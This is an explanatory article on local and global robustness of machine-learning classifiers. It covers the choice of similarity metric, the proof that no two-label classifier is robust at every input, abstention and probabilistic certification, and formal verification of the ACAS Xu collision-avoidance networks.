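# Local and global robustness of machine-learning models, and the choice of a similarity metric

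## What local and global robustness mean

A machine-learning model is robust if small changes to its input, or to the way its developers built it, change its behaviour only a little. For example, a camera may add noise to a picture, a nurse may round a blood-pressure reading, or an engineer may train the same network again with a different random seed (the number that determines the random choices made during training). If the model's answers stay nearly the same under such changes, its users have some reason to trust it outside the laboratory. Much of the literature is concerned with cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong answer can kill people.

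Local robustness is robustness to small deviations around one particular input. "Global robustness" has two meanings. In formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, it means robustness at all inputs. In some work on safety-critical engineering, it means robustness to combined deviations in anything that shapes the system's behaviour, including training data and design choices. To apply any of these definitions, someone must first decide which changes count as small.

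### Inputs as points, changes as lengths

A classifier is a model that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) treats an image classifier as a mathematical function that computes a probability for each class from the brightness values of the pixels and returns the label with the highest probability. An input with n features is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. For example, a loan applicant described by income and age is a point in a plane, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784-dimensional space. The inputs at which the label switches form the decision boundary.

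Take a toy classifier with two features, each between 0 and 1. It adds them and returns "positive" if the sum is at least 0.7. The input x = (0.50, 0.30) has the sum 0.80 and so gets the label "positive". Now compare it with x′ = (0.54, 0.27), where one feature has risen by 0.04 and the other has fallen by 0.03. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of such a change, and four are common:

- L1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07.
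- L2 takes the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length: √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05.
- L∞ (L-infinity) takes the largest single change: 0.04.
- L0 counts the features that changed: 2. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count.

A second variant, x″ = (0.56, 0.30), changes only one feature, by 0.06. The size of this change is 0.06 under L1, L2 and L∞, and 1 under L0. x′ is therefore nearer to x than x″ is under L2 and L∞, but farther under L1 and L0. Rescaling a whole norm would not change which variant is nearer under it, so the difference in order would remain.

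A norm yields a metric, which is a rule that assigns a distance to any two objects. The distance between two inputs is the size of the difference between them. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "metric" often means a performance score such as accuracy.) The analyst then picks a radius, usually written ε, and the neighbourhood of x is the set of all inputs within ε of it. With two features, the L∞ neighbourhood is a square, the L2 neighbourhood is a disc and the L1 neighbourhood is a diamond. The L0 neighbourhood with radius 1 is a cross whose arms run to the edges of the input space, because a single feature may change by any amount.

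### Local robustness

A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, for a given norm and radius ε, if every input in the neighbourhood of x gets the same label as x:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x)

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in slightly more complex notation before turning to global robustness. For a model that returns a number, the condition becomes |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a tolerance, instead of equality.

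With a radius of 0.06, the toy classifier is not robust at x under L∞, because both features may fall by 0.06 at once, to (0.44, 0.24), which lowers the sum to 0.68 and flips the label. Under L2 the sum can drop by at most 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085, to 0.715, so the label holds. It also holds under L1, where the sum cannot fall below 0.74. The same model, at the same input and radius, is therefore robust under L1 and L2 but not under L∞. Part of this difference is due to size, since at equal radius the L∞ square contains the L2 disc, which contains the L1 diamond. A smaller radius for L∞ could compensate for that, but because a square and a disc have different shapes, some variants will fall inside one and outside the other whatever the radii.

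The formula for local robustness does not require the label to be correct, so a network that labels a lorry as a cloud throughout the neighbourhood is locally robust there. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by starting from an input that the network classifies correctly and requiring that no small perturbation leads to a wrong label. A neighbourhood can also be defined without a norm. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, illustrate local robustness with a picture of a car, which should keep its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees. A rotation that small can change a great many pixels, so a pixel-based norm may well place the rotated picture far from the original.

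Local robustness is a property of a model at a particular input, so a single percentage for the whole model has to be an average over a set of inputs. Engineers would like to know whether the model is robust in every relevant neighbourhood. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that nobody has formally characterised the relevant neighbourhoods, and that in practice those around the inputs of a test set are often used instead. A reported figure of 80% means that the property holds, or that a verifier could prove it, at 80% of those test inputs. The figure gives no guarantee about inputs outside the tested neighbourhoods.

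### Global robustness over inputs

Verification researchers close that gap by imposing the requirement everywhere at once. Wang and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the distinction in this form: local robustness for one specific input, global robustness for all inputs simultaneously. Fukuda and colleagues state it for a numerical output f and a bounded input space Ω, in which every feature has a lower and an upper limit:

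for every x and x′ in Ω with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

In the local formula, x is fixed and only x′ varies. In the global formula both vary, so a proof has to compare two runs of the network over the whole input space, which takes far more computation. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that tools for local robustness scale to networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for the version of global robustness they study handled tens of neurons at most. Their own tool handles a few hundred.

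The extra effort is justified when nobody can list the important inputs in advance. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Two similar traffic situations should never produce drastically different control actions, even if neither was in the test set.

Applied directly to a classifier, global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. Athavale and colleagues call global robustness strictly stronger than local, and this version does imply local robustness at every input for the same norm and radius. But it is too strong to be useful, because any classifier that outputs more than one label has arbitrarily close inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. Verifiers therefore use weaker versions that allow either some change in a numerical output, as in the formula above, or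 certain changes of label.

### Global robustness over factors

The other meaning appears in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on certification, the process of showing that a system is safe enough to enter service. A working group at a research institute in Toulouse wrote it, with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms and research bodies.

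Their general definition starts from robustness analysis, which aims to quantify how small perturbations influence a system. They note that the result depends on what "small" and "perturbation" mean. They define a perturbation as an alteration of a numerical quantity that may lead to an erroneous value, though it can be of another nature for data other than images and signals. Deciding what counts as "small" requires a metric, and they consider a good similarity metric very difficult to design for data with many dimensions, "if possible at all". They conclude that metrics are "choices of the analyst and not intrinsic properties of the world", but add that metrics should still reflect real phenomena. A metric can therefore be a poor choice if it groups together situations that differ in ways the system's users care about.

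The white paper agrees with the verification literature on local robustness, except that it lets the response be "similar or identical", where a classifier's formula usually requires an identical label. It differs from that literature on global robustness, which Delseny and colleagues define by the combination of several deviations. A deviation may affect any factor that contributes to the system's behaviour, whether input data, a design choice, or an internal parameter or hyperparameter. A hyperparameter is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a step the training algorithm takes at each update.

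The word "combination" matters in this definition because an engineer who varies one factor at a time can miss an interaction, which is an effect that two factors have together but neither has alone. For example, a higher learning rate and a smaller training set might each be harmless separately but ruin the model when combined.

Delseny and colleagues also distinguish empirical estimates of robustness from provable guarantees. They prefer guarantees, but warn that these are harder to obtain and sometimes too conservative to be practical. Both estimates and guarantees depend on human decisions. Even randomly generated perturbations come from a domain whose metric, magnitude and structure someone has chosen, and that domain only approximates what happens in the world.

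The broader idea also appears without the word "global". In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) define the robustness of a learning system as the difference between its correctness before and after a perturbation of any component (the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework). A few lines later they use "local" for robustness at one input and "global" for robustness at all inputs, as in verification. Wang and colleagues surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of global robustness. When the term is used alone, readers have to work out whether it means global robustness over inputs or global robustness over factors.

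### Having one kind without the others

In a small constructed example, a model can have some of the three properties and lack others. Each of three models computes a score from the two features used earlier, x₁ and x₂, and returns "positive" when the score is at least 0.7. Distances are L∞ and the radius is 0.06. A model counts as locally robust if its label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of (0.50, 0.30). It counts as globally robust over inputs if the scores of any two inputs within 0.06 of each other differ by at most 0.15. To test robustness over factors, the developer trains each model four times, once for each combination of two seeds and two learning rates, and checks whether the label at (0.50, 0.30) is the same every time.

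| Model | Score | Local | Global over inputs | Global over factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ + x₂ | no | yes | no |
| B | 0 if x₁ is below 0.80, otherwise 1 | yes | no | no |
| C | 0 if x₁ is below 0.52, otherwise 1 | no | no | yes |

Model A is the toy classifier again. Its score never changes by more than 0.12 between near inputs, yet the label flips at (0.44, 0.24). One of its four training runs produces the score 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂, which is 0.67 at (0.50, 0.30), so the label there becomes negative. Model B is flat around (0.50, 0.30), but its score jumps from 0 to 1 between x₁ = 0.79 and x₁ = 0.81, and in one of its four runs the jump is at x₁ = 0.45. Training produces the same Model C every time, but its score jumps right beside the input of interest.

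The results in this table depend on two conventions. Model A can pass the global test and fail the local one only because the global test uses scores and the local test uses labels, which is also how Fukuda and colleagues pair their two definitions. If both tests used the same measure of output, any model that passed the global test would also pass the local one. Model C passes the last test only because the developer did not vary the input. Delseny and colleagues count input data among the factors, and if a study varied the input along with the seed, Model C would fail too.

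Real networks show a similar gap between local robustness and stability over factors. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the random seed and stopping each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for every network, with an L∞ radius of 0.007. On average, the verifier proved local robustness at 54.3% of the images, but the standard deviation across seeds was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. On a second task, detecting frost in images of the Martian surface, the spread in proved robustness reached 11.8 points.

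The experiment is small, with ten seeds and one architecture, and the verifier had only five minutes per image, so some failures may be due to the time limit. It also varied only one factor, so it only partly tests robustness over factors. Still, a guarantee for one trained network evidently need not hold for another network trained the same way.

### A common form

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition wide enough to hold all of this. They argue that "robust" is incomplete as a description of a single thing, and that a claim of robustness has four parts. The target is what should stay stable, for instance a prediction or a model's accuracy in use. The modifier is what changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention on the modifier within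 the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

for all m ∈ D_M: d_T(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α_T

T is the target, M the modifier, D_M the domain, α_T the tolerance, and d_T a function that measures the distance between two states of the target. The expression do(M) = m comes from the study of causation and means that someone sets M to the value m, rather than just observing that M has that value. Suppose a hospital compares a model's accuracy on X-rays from two scanners. If the newer scanner is in the emergency ward, where patients are sicker, the comparison mixes the effect of the scanner with that of the patients' condition. An intervention would change the scanner and keep the patients the same. Freiesleben and Grote add that nobody has to carry out the interventions, as long as the target would remain stable if someone did.

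In local robustness, the target is the label at x, the modifier is the input, the domain is the neighbourhood of radius ε around x, and the tolerance is zero. Global robustness over inputs applies the same requirement at every input. For robustness over factors, the modifier M is a list of settings (data, seed, learning rate) and the domain D_M is the set of combinations that the analyst admits. In the experiment by Le and Cao, the modifier was the seed and the target was a measure of local robustness, the share of images proved locally robust.

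The formula includes a distance for the target but not for the modifier. D_M is a set, which the analyst can define by a norm and a radius or by listing its members. Some factors can only be listed. Le and Cao, for example, used the seeds 10, 20, 30, ..., 100, and seed 10 is no more similar to seed 20 than to seed 90. Other factors allow several distances. For example, changing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 can be measured as an absolute increase of 0.001 or as a relative increase of 100%.

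So the analyst chooses both what counts as a near input or setting and what counts as a near output. The choice for inputs can determine whether the property is called robustness or fairness. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses the same formula for global robustness and global fairness, changing only the condition for two inputs to be similar. For robustness, each numerical feature may differ by a set amount and the categorical features must be identical. For fairness, the condition first separates sensitive attributes from the rest.

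The choice of what counts as a similar output gets less notice, perhaps because requiring "the same label" doesn't look like a choice. Athavale and colleagues describe a network that labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, "cat" with 60%. This is a failure under the plain definition, and also under an earlier version of global robustness that covers every input the network classifies with high confidence. They propose a weaker version in which two nearby inputs must share a label only if the network is confident about both. With a threshold of 80%, the dog picture doesn't violate this version, although the network is still not locally robust there. They defend the weaker version for systems that reject low-confidence answers or pass them to a person, but a system that acts on every answer would still pass the changed label to the user.

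Freiesleben and Grote also make the tolerance depend on how the model is used. They would allow much less tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. A criterion that only checks whether labels are equal ignores such differences, so a switch between two breeds of dog counts the same as a switch from "pedestrian" to "empty road".

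## A classifier with one feature: why no useful model is robust at every input

The conflict between using two labels and being robust at every input is easiest to see with a single feature, where L1, L2 and L∞ all reduce to the ordinary distance between two numbers. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use five training points. The inputs 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 have the label 0, and the inputs 0.7 and 1.0 have the label 1. A standard software library fits a linear rule to them:

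label 1 if 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0, otherwise label 0

The label switches where the left-hand side is zero, at x = 0.64735516 / 0.93198992, or about 0.6946. The rule labels all five training points correctly. Its robustness at a given point depends only on the point's distance from this threshold.

| Training point | Label | Distance to boundary | Robust at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.6946 | yes |
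| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3946 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2946 | yes |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.0054 | no |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.3054 | yes |

The point 0.7 fails because 0.69, which is 0.01 away, gets the label 0. A developer could truthfully report that the model is robust at 80% of its training points within a radius of 0.1, or at 100% of them within a radius of 0.005.

The learning algorithm put the boundary very close to 0.7. A rule that switched at 0.55, midway between 0.4 and 0.7, would be just as accurate and robust at all five points for any radius below 0.15. But it would still have fragile inputs. At radius 0.1, the learned rule is not robust at any input between about 0.5946 and 0.7946, an interval twice as wide as the radius. Moving the boundary to 0.55 shifts that interval to between 0.45 and 0.65.

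### Why some input always fails

The same thing happens with any number of features. Suppose that a classifier uses at least two labels and is robust at every input for some radius ε greater than zero. Take an input a with one label and an input b with another, and place a chain of evenly spaced points on the straight line between them:

sᵢ = a + (i/N)(b − a), for i = 0, 1, ..., N

Neighbouring points in the chain are ‖b − a‖/N apart, which is at most ε if N is large enough. If the model were robust at every point in the chain, s₁ would have the same label as a (which is s₀), s₂ would have the same label as s₁, and so on up to b. But b was chosen to have a different label from a, so at least two neighbouring points have different labels, and the model is not robust at either of them.

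In the example, a chain from 0.4 to 0.7 with steps of 0.1 passes through 0.5 and 0.6, and the label flips on the last step. With a radius of 0.001, the chain has 300 steps, and the label flips between 0.694 and 0.695. A smaller radius narrows the range of fragile inputs but does not eliminate it.

The proof works for any norm and any kind of model. Its only strong assumption is that every point of the chain is a possible input. The chain does not have to follow a straight line. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the proof for any path-connected input space, meaning one where a continuous path of possible inputs joins any two inputs.

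Izza and Marques-Silva prove the slightly stronger result that some single input is not robust at any radius, however small. With one feature, we can find such an input by repeatedly halving an interval whose ends have different labels, such as the one from 0.4 to 0.7. The midpoint, 0.55, has the label 0, so the ends of the interval from 0.55 to 0.7 still have different labels, and the search continues there. The intervals shrink towards 0.69459..., and every neighbourhood of that number contains inputs of both labels.

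Computers store numbers with limited precision, but this helps little. If the feature has two decimals, 0.69 gets the label 0, 0.70 gets the label 1, and no input lies between them. With a radius below 0.01, each neighbourhood contains a single input, so the model is trivially robust everywhere. With a radius of 0.01 or more, 0.69 and 0.70 are in each other's neighbourhoods, and the chain exists again. Izza and Marques-Silva make the same point about categorical features under L0, where a radius of 1 already allows a chain that changes one feature at a time.

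Allowing a tolerance on a numerical output avoids the problem. The score 0.93198992x − 0.64735516 changes by less than 0.094 when x changes by at most 0.1, so it meets Fukuda and colleagues' definition of global robustness with a radius of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.094. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that this is of little interest for a classifier, because two nearly equal scores can still lead to different labels.

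### Is certification futile?

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much larger conclusion from the fragile input, that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They rely on a 2019 definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant in some set around that input. No classifier with two labels meets this condition at its own decision boundary. In the 2025 conference version, they soften "necessarily futile" to "can be ineffective", but still claim that robustness results from the annual competition for neural-network verifiers are "necessarily incorrect", because the organisers sample inputs from existing datasets and so miss the fragile ones.

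They are right about the definition if "any input" includes inputs on the boundary. A recent tutorial has the same flaw. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a model certifiable if a program can return a nonzero radius of robustness for a given input, and at the boundary no such radius exists. What researchers compute in practice, however, is a radius for one input at a time, which can be large, small or zero. Brau and colleagues obtain it from the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the model's scores can change per unit of change in the input. Under L2, the label at x cannot change within the radius

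(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

For a model that chooses between two labels by the sign of a single score, this simplifies to the absolute value of the score divided by L. In the example, L is the slope, 0.932. At an input of 0.7, the score is about 0.0050, so the radius is 0.0054, as in the table. At 0.4 the radius is 0.2946, and at the boundary it is zero.

The label at 0.4 stays the same under any change to the input smaller than 0.29, even though the input 0.6946 is fragile. Izza and Marques-Silva define local robustness for a given input, so a verifier that proves it for a particular image is correct by their own definition.

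They object more convincingly to reports that cover only a fixed test set, which they say defeat the purpose of machine learning, since people build models to handle new inputs. But each new answer can also come with a certificate while the model is in use. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, start from the same impossibility ("No useful classifier can be robust everywhere") and give it as the reason to certify individual outputs. Someone who receives the label 1 and the radius 0.0054 for the input 0.7 can judge whether the measuring instrument is that accurate, though nobody can promise that the next input will get a useful radius.

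This kind of certification has also spread to large models. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified networks with one to two billion parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Futile" is therefore too strong, although the impossibility proof still stands.

Izza and Marques-Silva also tested their claim on five neural networks. They gave a solver two copies of each network and had it search for two inputs within a set L∞ distance of each other that get different labels. For three of the networks, the solver found such a pair at radii of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001, in under a minute each time. For the other two, it timed out after an hour. Since the proof guarantees that such pairs exist, the experiment mainly measures how quickly a solver can find one. It does not show whether the pairs resemble inputs the network would receive in use.

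### Restricting the claim to inputs that can occur

Fragile inputs may not matter if they never occur. Suppose genuine inputs in the example lie either between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.7 and 1. A chain with steps of 0.1 cannot cross the gap. If perturbed inputs must also be genuine, the learned rule is robust at every genuine input, including 0.7, for any radius below 0.3.

The answer changes if a faulty sensor can turn a genuine 0.7 into 0.65, a value that no genuine case has. The learned rule then fails at 0.7 again. A rule that switches at 0.55 still passes, but only for radii below 0.15. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove the general form of this limit in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, showing that if a model is robust at radius ε at two inputs with different labels, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. An analyst who restricts the inputs therefore has to decide whether the restriction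 also applies to perturbed inputs.

The claim that no input falls between 0.4 and 0.7 also needs support, and five training points outside that range are weak evidence for it. Izza and Marques-Silva object to guarantees for a finite list of inputs because nobody would need a machine-learning model if the inputs were known in advance. They see similar limits in guarantees for whole regions. The objection is less convincing for regions, because an engineer can know that a quantity never falls between 0.4 and 0.7 without knowing the label of every value outside that range.

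When the input space is restricted, Hornischer groups the admissible inputs into clusters, where two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of admissible inputs with steps shorter than ε joins them. A model that is robust at every admissible input must give all inputs in a cluster the same label, though it can label different clusters differently. With a radius of 0.2, a single admissible input at 0.55 would join the two halves of the example into one cluster, and no robust model could then give 0.4 and 0.7 different labels. Hornischer points out that in many tasks inputs with different correct labels lie within ε of each other, so no clean separation exists. A radius that is too large, or a metric that places different cases close together, can therefore prevent a robust model from making distinctions it is supposed to make.

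### Letting the model abstain

Leino and colleagues keep all inputs and allow the model to refuse an answer. They add an output ⊥, meaning "abstain", and call a model F globally robust at radius ε if

for every x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε: F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

Two regions with different labels must then have a band of abstention at least ε wide between them. The width of this band is a distance in the input space, whereas other definitions use the model's confidence. Leino and colleagues build such a model by taking an ordinary classifier and withholding every answer they cannot certify at radius ε/2. They assume the worst case, in which the winning score falls and every rival score rises as fast as their Lipschitz constants allow. If a rival score could catch up within a distance of ε/2, the model abstains.

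With ε = 0.1, the learned rule abstains within 0.05 of its boundary, from 0.6446 to 0.7446. A change of 0.1 can move an input of 0.75 into this band, but not far enough to get the label 0. If every answer had to be locally robust at the full radius of 0.1, the band would need to be twice as wide, from 0.5946 to 0.7946.

The model now gives no answer for 0.7, which the original rule labelled correctly. Better training can reduce such abstentions. Leino and colleagues count abstention on a training point as an error, which pushes the boundary away from the data. With a boundary at 0.55, the band would run from 0.50 to 0.60 and contain none of the five points.

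On real data, the accuracy lost by requiring robustness depends heavily on the radius. Leino and colleagues report the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies as robust, so a model can't score well by always abstaining. For handwritten digits, the share was 95.7% at an L2 radius of 0.3 and 62.8% at a radius of 1.58. For small colour photographs in ten categories, it was 58.4% at a radius of about 0.14.

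Abstention also leaves a sudden change at each edge of the band. Between 0.7447 and 0.7445 the output goes from label 1 to no answer (⊥), and if ⊥ counts as a third label, the chain argument still applies. This change may be harmless in a clinic where a doctor takes over the unanswered cases, but it is more dangerous in a moving car if nobody is ready to drive.

The software that decides when to abstain can be wrong as well. Tobler and colleagues examined the code released by Leino and colleagues. They trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled them in the next, which left the true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The code computed constants that were far too small and reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues constructed counterexamples for 8,682 of the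 images it had certified. They also found that the code certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary and its correct radius is zero. They then wrote their own certifier and proved its code correct with a program verifier.

### Asking only for high probability

A weaker demand is that fragile inputs be rare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define the robustness risk as the probability that an input drawn at random from a distribution D has a violation somewhere in its neighbourhood. If a violation means a change of label, the risk at radius r is

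P(some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r has f(x′) ≠ f(x)), with x drawn from D

For the learned rule at radius 0.1, the result depends on D, even if perturbed inputs can take any value:

- With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 20%.
- With inputs spread evenly over the ranges from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1, it is 13.5%.
- With inputs spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, it is 97%.

Li and colleagues reject the uniform distribution over the whole input space because it does not correspond to meaningful inputs. They prefer a probabilistic program, a model that generates new examples of a class through a series of random choices. Experts can design its structure. They also want the distribution to overlap as little as possible with the true borders between classes. This brings back a weaker version of the gap, since ambiguous inputs have little effect on the risk if the program rarely generates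 them.

A random sample is enough to estimate the risk. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 inputs suffice to come within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But checking whether a sampled input has a violation nearby is hard for a large network. Li and colleagues therefore add a threshold t and let an input pass if violations make up at most a share t of its neighbourhood. With t at 10%, the fragile stretch in the example shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. With t at 50%, it disappears, because even at the boundary only half of the neighbourhood has the other label.

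*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) criticises such thresholds as extra parameters that need their own justification. It adds that the resulting guarantees, which bound the probability that another probability stays below a limit, are hard to interpret. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations, the small changes that an attacker computes to alter the output, take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. A low share of violations is therefore more reassuring against sensor noise than against an attacker who searches for the remaining violations.

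### Hornischer's four principles

Hornischer, a philosopher in Munich, asks whether any definition of robustness could avoid these compromises. He leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined and starts from four principles that look desirable at first sight:

- *Factivity*: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- *Robustness*: whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
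- *Countermodels*: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent at some input, there is an input at which it is robustly absent.
- *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then it is also trustworthy that a small change cannot trick the model into that behaviour.

He proves that the four together make trustworthy behaviour trivial, meaning it has no decision boundary. If one input similar to x shows the behaviour, all inputs similar to x show it.

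The behaviour "gives the label 1" illustrates the proof. Suppose that it is trustworthy, and that some input lacks the label 1 although a similar input has it. A small change to the first input can then trick the model into the label 1. By Moore-closure, "cannot be tricked into the label 1" is also trustworthy, and it is absent at this input. By Countermodels, it is therefore robustly absent at some input z, which means that the model can be tricked into the label 1 at every input near z. So no input near z has the label 1, yet a small change to z produces it, which is a contradiction. In the example with radius 0.1, the inputs that a small change can trick into the label 1 run from 0.5946 to 0.6946. This interval is 0.1 wide and a neighbourhood is 0.2 wide, so no neighbourhood fits inside it.

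The theorem covers any notion of robustness that satisfies the four principles and some basic rules of logic, such as the rule that a model which robustly shows two behaviours together robustly shows each of them. It does not rule out a notion that violates one of the principles, and Hornischer thinks giving one up is more plausible than accepting triviality. The obvious one to give up is Countermodels. It is reasonable for the behaviour "gives the label 7", since a clearly written 2 is robustly not a 7. For "cannot be tricked into the label 7", it requires an input that can be tricked into that label and is surrounded entirely by inputs that can be too, and there is little reason to expect such an input to exist.

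Hornischer compares three definitions. One, robustness with a fixed radius, satisfies all four principles if "trustworthy" just means "always robust", so it becomes trivial on a connected input space, as the chain argument also shows. Another definition is probabilistic and requires similar inputs to show the behaviour with a probability above some threshold. It can avoid triviality by violating the Countermodels principle. Hornischer considers this definition promising but unfinished.

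His remaining definition requires only that each input with the behaviour have some positive radius, which can differ between inputs. This definition also violates Countermodels. Nobody needs to choose a radius, or a norm either, because a positive radius under one of the usual norms implies one under the others. But Hornischer finds the definition too weak. Any network that labels an input "stop sign" when a continuous score exceeds 0.9 is robust about stop signs in this sense, however badly its developers trained it. In the one-feature example, the label 0 satisfies the definition and the label 1 does not, only because the rule assigns the boundary point to the label 1. Replacing "≥" with ">" in the rule reverses the result.

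## A collision-avoidance network: proving robustness at one input and at all inputs

ACAS Xu is a system that gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It selects the advice using a table of scores that takes up more than two gigabytes, too much for the computers on current aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table in less than three megabytes and performed as well as the table in simulations. The networks have become a standard test for verifiers because they are small and their inputs have a physical meaning.

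Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the aircraft's own speed and the intruder's speed. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The designers rounded this time to fixed steps.

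The network has six layers between input and output, with 300 ReLU units in total. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) receives a number z and returns the larger of z and 0. In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the solver of the same name, Katz and colleagues note that engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot rule out a fault at an input that nobody simulated, so Katz and colleagues looked for proofs.

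Like any classifier that uses more than one label, the network must change its advice somewhere in its input space. For example, it may advise a right turn when an intruder is slightly to the left, and a left turn when the intruder is slightly to the right.

### Three definitions

Katz and colleagues compare local robustness, which requires an unchanged label around one input x₀, with global robustness over inputs, which they state for a region D and with a tolerance on the score of every label. They add a hybrid, which keeps x₀ fixed but uses the tolerance:

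for every label ℓ and every x within ε of x₀: |C(x, ℓ) − C(x₀, ℓ)| < δ

Here C(x, ℓ) is the network's score for label ℓ. As before, ε is the radius and δ is the tolerance, although the paper uses δ for the radius and ε for the tolerance.

The local definition requires a separate radius for each input, because robustness varies with the distance to the decision boundary. The global definition needs only one radius and one tolerance for the whole region, and the tolerance allows the network's advice to change. But Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen units, so they recommended the hybrid for the time being.

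The hybrid definition alone does not guarantee that the advice stays the same. If every score moves by less than δ, the winner is guaranteed to remain the winner only if its lead at x₀ is at least 2δ. With δ = 0.02 and a lead of 0.03, the winning score could rise and the runner-up fall by 0.016 each, which would change the advice.

### From a definition to a query

To prove a property, the solver searches for a violation. For local robustness under L∞, the query requires each of the five inputs to lie within ε of its value at x₀ (ten linear inequalities) and the network's advice to differ from its advice at x₀. An input that meets these requirements is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, the network is robust at x₀. For the hybrid, the query requires some score to differ by at least δ from its value at x₀, instead of requiring different advice.

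Reluplex can handle L1 and L∞ because both reduce to linear constraints and ReLUs. The Euclidean norm, L2, does not, so the choice of metric depended partly on what the solver could express.

The ReLUs make the search hard. Each is either active, passing on a positive number unchanged, or inactive, returning 0. Once the solver fixes the state of every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which are fairly easy to solve. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids most of these case splits by working out which ReLUs can have only one state in the region under study.

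For example, suppose a ReLU receives 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.3. If each feature stays within 0.06 of the input (0.50, 0.30), this number lies between 0.22 and 0.58, so the ReLU is always active and needs no split. If both features can take any value from 0 to 1, the number ranges from −1.3 to 1.7, and the solver may have to examine both states. Larger regions leave more ReLUs that may need a split. At one of the test points in *Reluplex*, the proof of local robustness took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025 and about four hours at 0.1.

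A global robustness query contains two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair, and constraints that keep the inputs within ε of each other. For ACAS Xu, this doubles the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600. The region D is also usually much larger than the neighbourhood of a single input, so fewer ReLUs have a known state.

### The same network under three tolerances

Katz and colleagues tested the hybrid definition on one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary inputs, with a radius of 0.018. The table shows whether the network was robust.

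| Point | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.02 | Tolerance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes |

The same network is robust at three, four or all five points, depending on the tolerance. At point 1, the largest possible change in any score is at least 0.02 but less than 0.03. At point 4, it is between 0.01 and 0.02. Katz and colleagues list the choice of points, radius and tolerance as an open problem.

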